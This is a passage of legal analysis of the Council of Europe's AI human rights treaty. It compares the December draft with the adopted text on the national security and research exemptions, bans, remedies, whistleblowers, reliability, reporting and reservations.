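Babická and Giacomin call Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and contrast it with the approach of the European Court of Human Rights. The court reviews restrictions on rights even when governments invoke national security, usually examining whether they have a legitimate aim and are necessary and proportionate. It has not been consistent about how much freedom to give governments. In ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, a civil society coalition had asked the negotiators to reject blanket security exemptions. The Parliamentary Assembly also proposed narrowing the exemption, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

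Existing human rights treaties still bind security services, which is the standard reply to critics of the exemption. According to the Explanatory Report, the AI treaty is not meant to create new human rights, so a government that uses the exemption takes no right away from anyone. But this reply leaves out the duties the treaty adds to make existing rights easier to protect, such as assessing risks in advance. These duties are most useful where people cannot easily go to court, as with secret surveillance, whose targets usually do not know that they have anything to complain about.

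The reply still has some force for members of the Council of Europe, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds all of them and people can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. Five states that signed the AI convention are outside that system: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. For them, "applicable international law" means the obligations they have accepted elsewhere. All five are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, but only Uruguay accepts the jurisdiction of a regional human rights court. Canada and Uruguay let individuals complain to the UN committee that monitors the Covenant, but the United States, Japan and Israel do not. The committee's findings do not bind states as a judgment would.

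The United States has also long maintained that the Covenant does not apply to its actions outside its territory. On that view, the Covenant hardly restricts American surveillance of foreigners abroad, and the "understanding" in Article 3(2) adds nothing. The Explanatory Report requires security measures to be necessary and proportionate, but this does not solve the problem because the requirement applies only within the scope of each state's existing obligations.

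Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that, according to Eurasia Group analyst Nick Reiners, the security exemption means the treaty would not affect Israel's use of AI to select and attack targets in Gaza. Choosing military targets probably falls under the defence exclusion instead, but the result is the same. The laws of war still apply to those attacks, and Israel's signature on the AI treaty adds no further restrictions.

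A Party does not have to announce that it is using the security exemption. The declarations that Norway, Ukraine and the EU made under Article 3(1)(b) concern private actors, and another EU declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database sets out where the treaty applies. In the EU the exemption will probably apply in full, because the AI Act, the EU's main means of implementing the treaty, also excludes military, defence and national security uses. Elsewhere, a government could exempt a surveillance system without telling the other Parties that the system exists.

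## Research, bans, remedies and other disputed provisions

Each of the three private-sector options in the Council of Europe's December draft had its own clause on research. The clauses differed on how early in an AI system's life the treaty should begin to apply.

Option A excluded research and development unless someone tested or "otherwise used" the system in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Option B did the same, but one of its bracketed versions extended the exception to systems "designed" or "developed" in such ways. Since AI research consists largely of designing and developing systems, this wording would have removed much of the exemption. An alternative proposal, in brackets below option B, would have put research expressly "within the scope" of the treaty.

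Option C did not exempt research from the treaty's duties either. It provided only that the treaty would not "prevent" research that complied with a Party's domestic law, so nobody could have used those duties to stop such research.

### When research is exempt

Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe's adopted text is closest to option A, but it exempts research and development only if the system is "not yet made available for use", a condition that none of the December wordings contained. The exemption also does not cover "testing or similar activities" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

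Suppose a university trains a model to predict which prisoners will reoffend, and tests it only in its laboratory, on old and anonymised court records. The research is exempt because nobody else can use the model and no prisoner's release depends on it. If a parole board then pilots the model on prisoners whose cases it is deciding, the treaty applies to the pilot, even if the university still calls it research, because a wrong score could keep someone in prison. The treaty probably also applies if the board runs the model on current prisoners but hides the scores from its members. No decision would change, but the trial would use personal data about identifiable people, and Article 3(3) requires only a "potential" to interfere with their rights.

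The exemption may also be temporary. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, research systems that are made available for use must "in principle" comply with the treaty, including in their design and development. A university that hopes to supply its model to parole boards therefore has a reason to document its training data from the start. However, this rule appears only in the report. Under the report, exempt research should also respect human rights law, domestic law and professional ethical standards.

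Two other articles apply to research regardless of the exemption. Article 13 calls on governments to enable "controlled environments" in which developers can test systems under an authority's supervision. Article 25(2) requires Parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that have arisen in research.

The research exemption in Article 3(3) has a condition about testing and also requires that the system has not yet been "made available for use". Under option A, a team studying a system already on the market could have claimed the exemption. Marc Rotenberg, who took part in the drafting as head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, mentions only the testing condition when he summarises the exemption in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025). The treaty does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether a company that uses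 a system only internally has left the research stage. The Explanatory Report lists making a system available as a separate step before deployment, which suggests that the exemption can end before anyone has used the system.

### The other provisions side by side

| Provision | December draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium or ban | "assess the need" for one |
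| Whistleblowers | "ensure protection" (whole article in brackets) | No article |
| Health and environment | "preserve health [and the environment]" | Preamble only |
| Remedies | For human rights violations or, alternatively, "unlawful harm or damage" | "to the extent remedies are required" by international obligations |
| Reliability | "ensure" a list of requirements, possibly only "promote" reliability | "promote the reliability" of systems |
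| Accountability | Measures "[that seek] to ensure" it | Measures "to ensure" it |
| Human rights | AI activities "compatible" with obligations | AI activities "consistent" with obligations |
| Reporting | No article | A report within two years, then periodically |
| Federal states | "to be drafted" | A reservation for federal states |
| Reservations | "[No reservation may be made]" | None, apart from the federal one |

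The text of 15 March 2024, which the CAI had just finished, already contains all of these changes, so the negotiators made them in less than three months. The Parliamentary Assembly tried to reverse several of them in April, but the ministers put none of its eleven amendments into the treaty.

### Bans

The December draft would have required each Party to set up some way of imposing a moratorium or ban on uses of AI "considered incompatible" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, for example by giving a regulator the power to stop them. It did not specify who would decide which uses were incompatible. Article 16(4) of the adopted text gives that decision to each Party, and requires a Party only to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure.

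The duty in Article 16(4) is odd, because it arises only once a government has concluded that a use of AI is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and then requires the government only to consider what to do about it. Article 4 partly makes up for this by requiring measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with a Party's human rights obligations. A government that found a use in breach of those obligations would therefore have to do more than consider its response.

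Article 16(4) of the treaty leaves open whether any AI system needs prohibiting, so Rotenberg is too generous in writing that the treaty "recognizes the need to prohibit certain AI systems". The December draft did not prohibit anything either, and it too allowed "other appropriate measures" in place of a ban. The Council of Europe's report on the December plenary records that the delegations discussed two stronger measures, neither of which got into the draft. One was "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the treaty itself would forbid, and the other was a proposed duty to terminate AI systems "if human control was no longer possible".

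The lack of red lines was among the European Data Protection Supervisor's main complaints on 11 March 2024, the day the last plenary opened. The EDPS (2024) was "deeply concerned" that the draft neither prohibited any use of AI from the outset nor gave governments clear criteria or examples for deciding what to prohibit. He recalled that red lines had received "very broad support" in the CAHAI, the CAI's predecessor. He also feared that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently. Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) gives the example of social scoring, which EU countries must ban under the AI Act but other Parties to the treaty might not. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that observed the negotiations, nonetheless called itself "cautiously optimistic" about the treaty.

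The case for general wording is that the treaty has to suit many legal systems and a technology that changes quickly. The Explanatory Report says the principles were kept general on purpose, so that governments could apply them flexibly in "rapidly changing contexts". Later instruments could add the details. The CAI's original mandate, which Ævarsdóttir quotes in her report for the Council of Europe, already mentioned additional instruments on the use of AI in specific sectors, and the treaty's preamble allows for them. In its April opinion, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly accepted this reasoning and offered to help prepare such instruments, but it still wanted to restore the duty to set up mechanisms for bans.

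The EDPS's example partly supports both sides. He suggested following the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, and its protocol against human cloning. The protocol was a separate instrument that followed a more general treaty, as supporters of a framework would recommend. But the Oviedo Convention itself prohibits some practices, such as choosing a child's sex for non-medical reasons, so a general treaty can include red lines.

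Leaving the details for later works better for technical standards than for bans. A protocol on prohibited uses would bind only the states that accepted it, and the governments most likely to use AI in those ways would have the least reason to join. Adding a ban to the treaty itself would be even harder, because an amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it.

### Whistleblowers, health and the environment

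Delegations discussed adding an article on whistleblowers at the plenary in early December. It appeared in brackets in the draft ten days later and was gone by mid-March. It would have required Parties to protect people who reported AI activities that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. All that remains of it is a passage in the commentary on transparency and oversight, which describes protecting "internal whistleblowers" from retaliation as "one option, in some cases". The Assembly proposed restoring the article almost word for word.

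The treaty does not require a Party without a law protecting whistleblowers to pass one. This is a loss, because outsiders often cannot see how an organisation builds or tests an AI system. Whistleblowers in many countries can still rely on general laws.

The omission of the article on health and the environment is more surprising, because health had looked settled in December. In January, delegations were still discussing whether to give both subjects more prominence, including mental health and AI's use of water and energy, according to the Council of Europe's report on that month's plenary. The negotiators then removed the whole article. The preamble, which imposes no duties, now encourages "consideration" of wider risks, including risks to health, the environment and employment.

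The negotiators may have wanted to confine the treaty to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Explanatory Report describes as its focus. The commentary allows risk assessments to take the environment into account "where appropriate", and Article 19 includes environmental implications among the subjects of public consultation. The treaty would still not require a government to assess a large data centre's water use before approving it. Global Partners Digital saw the lack of separate provisions on labour, health and the environment as a sign that the treaty might neglect the priorities of countries outside the Global North.

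### Remedies

One wording in the December draft would have given people and companies a remedy for "unlawful harm or damage" to their rights. The adopted Article 14 covers only violations of human rights, and only where a Party's international obligations already require a remedy. It therefore provides no remedy for someone who loses a loan because of a software error that doesn't violate their human rights.

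The limit probably matters less than it appears to for human rights violations, because the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both require effective remedies for violations of the rights they protect. It matters more where a state has not accepted a particular right or disputes how far its obligations extend to the conduct of private companies.

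The second paragraph of Article 14 is more useful. If a system could "significantly affect" human rights, a Party must ensure that relevant information about the system and its use is documented. Affected people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. In the earlier example, a prisoner who was refused parole partly because of the model's score could use these provisions to challenge the refusal. The right to complain was still in brackets in December, so the final text is firmer on this point.

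A government might argue that the limit in the first paragraph also applies to the second, because the second has "the aim of supporting" the first. The Explanatory Report suggests otherwise, since it calls the second paragraph's requirements "specific new obligations". But it lets each Party decide which effects on human rights are significant.

### Reliability

The December draft's article on reliability named eleven kinds of requirement, including safety, accuracy, cybersecurity and data quality. Depending on which bracketed text was kept, a Party would have had to either ensure that such requirements applied or only promote reliability, with requirements as one possible method. The negotiators chose promotion and cut the list to "quality and security", requirements that a Party's measures "could include". The word "safety" does not appear in the adopted text, although Article 13 is titled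 "Safe innovation".

Delegations had asked in December whether the list was too "granular" and would go out of date. That was a reasonable worry about some of the terms, and most of the list survives in the Explanatory Report. But the negotiators did not have to weaken the duty itself to address this worry. They could have required adequate safety and security in general terms and left the details to technical standards.

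### Changes that strengthened the text

The negotiators chose the stronger wording on both disputed points about accountability. The December draft left open whether measures had to "ensure" accountability or only "seek" to ensure it, which a government can do by making a reasonable effort. It also left open whether accountability would cover only violations of human rights or all "adverse impacts" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 9 of the final convention uses "ensure" and "adverse impacts". The negotiators also dropped the optional "seek to" from the article on privacy, but kept the weaker wording in Article 5, on democratic institutions.

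The change from "compatible" to "consistent" in Article 4 is much less important. In English, "consistent" may suggest closer agreement with human rights obligations. But the equally authentic French text uses "compatibles" in Article 1 where the English has "consistent", so it would be hard to base a legal argument on the difference.

The provisions on testing became slightly stronger. The December draft envisaged tests before a system's first use, and Article 16 of the adopted text adds tests after significant modifications, though both only "where appropriate". In the March text, a Party's risk measures "should" meet a list of requirements, such as monitoring and documentation. An edit after the last plenary removed "should", which made the list binding. The negotiators had, however, removed a December requirement to publish information about risk management in appropriate cases.

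The reporting duty in Article 24 is the clearest addition. It covers what Parties do about both public authorities and private companies, but not their use of the national security exemption. The Conference of the Parties will choose the format and can make recommendations, a power that was still in brackets in December. It cannot penalise a Party for a poor report. The Assembly hoped that reporting and peer pressure would lead governments to do more over time.

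No report is due yet, and the two-year period for submitting one has probably not begun. In general treaty law, a state or organisation becomes a party only once the treaty is in force for it. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes the EU as the treaty's first Party. If the two years ran from the EU's ratification, its report would be due in May 2028.

### Federal states and reservations

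A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of part of it. The December draft would have banned reservations, although a footnote left the question open. Article 34 of the adopted text keeps the ban, except for the federal reservation in Article 33.

Federal governments often cannot order their states or provinces to pass laws. Article 33 lets a federal country take on the treaty's obligations only as far as its division of powers allows, as long as the treaty applies to the central government. The Explanatory Report justifies this as a way to attract as many countries as possible and cites a similar clause in the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime. The United States used that clause when it ratified the cybercrime treaty in 2006.

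The exception could leave a large gap, because state and local governments run most American police forces and prisons. If the United States ratified the treaty with this reservation, it would cover a federal prison that used the model to predict reoffending. If a state parole board used the model, the federal government might only have to send the state the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage it to act.
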